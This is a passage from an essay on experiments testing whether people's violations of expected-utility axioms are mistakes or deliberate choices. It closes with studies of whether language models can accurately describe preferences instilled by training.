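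As a check, Benjamin and colleagues also invited students to reconsider answers that were already consistent, and these made up about half of the invitations. The returning students revised only 1.9% of the consistent answers, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent ones, so they didn't change answers merely because they were asked to reconsider. But they may still have wanted to appear consistent, which would also lead them to correct inconsistent answers and leave consistent ones alone. The researchers acknowledge that any method that helps people see their inconsistencies creates some pressure to remove them.

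Inconsistencies involving one of the six parts of independence didn't become less common over either session. Benjamin and colleagues call this part the irrelevance of background counterfactuals. It concerns whether people may judge a result by comparing it with what might have happened instead, as they do when they feel the regret that can explain Allais's pattern. If the students had only been trying to look consistent, we would expect them to have corrected these answers too.

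Unlike the other experiments, this one also produced evidence about utility functions. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a standard utility function in which one number measures how cautious a person is, and treated departures from it as errors. The variance of the errors fell by 70% between the first choices and the end of the second session. Average caution showed no systematic change, though the estimates were imprecise.

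Reconsidering therefore seems to have made the students' choices more consistent without changing how cautious they were on average. If their final choices are closer to what they endorse, their first choices roughly showed how cautious the group wanted to be. Individual students' first choices could still have been too bold or too cautious, with these errors cancelling out across the group. The fitting assumes that each student has a utility function of the standard form, so it can't show whether the students would endorse one.

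### The same method with the opposite result

A variation on the Nielsen and Rehbeck experiment reached almost the opposite conclusion. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that absurd rules had made the axioms beside them look better than they were. They also thought the original lotteries gave people no sign of why they might want to break an axiom. In their 2022 experiment in Bonn, they showed people only sensible axioms and called them "choice assistants" instead of rules.

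They also laid out the lotteries in a table so that people could see what each would pay in the same circumstances. In one choice, a random number determined which column applied.

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%, so dominance requires people to take the first. But if the last column comes up, someone who took the first lottery gets nothing and knows that the second would have paid €30. A person who dreads regretting their choice might reasonably take the second.

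Among the 237 participants in the main part of the study, support for the axioms ranged from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. Branch independence requires that if two lotteries have a part in common, replacing that part with the same thing in both doesn't change which one a person prefers. Savage used this principle when he set aside tickets 35 to 100. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, 82% had adopted it. The two experiments explained the axiom differently and drew on different people, but a gap this large suggests that the presentation strongly affected approval.

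Everyone could then revise any of their answers, including consistent ones and those about axioms they hadn't adopted. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing and following the axiom, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Of the 948 person-axiom pairs, 240 fell into one of these groups, and about 70% of those counted as intentional. For dominance, the two groups were about the same size.

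Much of the disagreement with the earlier study arises because the two studies counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck examined revisions only by people who had adopted the axiom, which left out anyone who had rejected it from the start. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share fell from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 91% to 63% for branch independence.

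Including the people who had rejected an axiom creates a different problem, because someone who declined the axiom at the start, broke it and then left every answer alone counts as breaking it on purpose. To count as having made a mistake, a person had to change their lottery choices. Herweg and colleagues considered whether tiredness could explain their result, and pointed out that people had changed their minds about the axiom in 29% of the intentional cases. In the other 71%, they had declined the axiom at the start and never adopted it. Some may have had a considered objection, while others may have preferred to choose for themselves and seen no reason to think about it again.

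A further 112 people saw the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and chances, so they couldn't see what the other lottery would have paid in the same circumstances. None of them broke dominance, compared with 52% in the main experiment. But for transitivity and branch independence, the intentional share was still over 80%. Regret can't easily explain these violations, because the lists gave people little to base it on.

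When regret does explain a choice, the person's utility function needn't differ from the values they endorse. As with Allais's problem, we could count "€0" and "€0 after missing €30" as different outcomes. Someone who takes the second lottery to avoid the latter might then satisfy all the axioms and endorse the utility function that fits their choices. Experimenters would record a deliberate violation of the axioms only because they described the outcomes as amounts of money.

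### Language models that describe their own choices

None of these experiments could check what people said about themselves against known preferences. With a language model, researchers can set the preferences by training and then ask about them. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays, using randomly generated weights for the features of each. For example, a model might learn to give more weight to how quiet a flat is than to its natural light. When asked how much weight they gave each feature, the models gave answers that tracked the weights from training. Further training in describing these weights made the answers more accurate.

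*Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, reports a similar result for attitudes to risk. They trained models on examples of risky economic decisions that never described the behaviour as risky. The models could still describe themselves as inclined to take risks.

These experiments compare a model's choices with its beliefs about those choices. Even an accurate report may cover only part of the model's VNM utility function. A model could report exactly how it weighs quiet against light when choosing between flats that are certain to be available, and still be wrong about which gambles it would take.

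An accurate answer also doesn't show that the model endorses its weights. Suppose training gives quiet a randomly drawn weight of 0.7, and the model reports 0.7. The report is correct, but the model would have had equal reason to report 0.2 if the draw had been 0.2. Training it to report its weights more accurately would improve its self-knowledge, but wouldn't give it any reason to approve of those weights.

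*Utility Engineering* fits utility functions to the preferences that models state, rather than setting the preferences in advance. It reports that these functions stayed similar when the questions were reworded or translated, which makes it less likely that the answers depended on a particular phrase. But a model that has to pick one of two outcomes can't easily show that it has no preference between them, so a stable function may still rank outcomes that the model would leave unranked.

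To test which values a model endorses, researchers could show it the weights its choices imply and a principle it accepted earlier, and let it revise either one. They would also need to offer it some bad principles, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with people, in case it has learned to agree with whatever it is shown.
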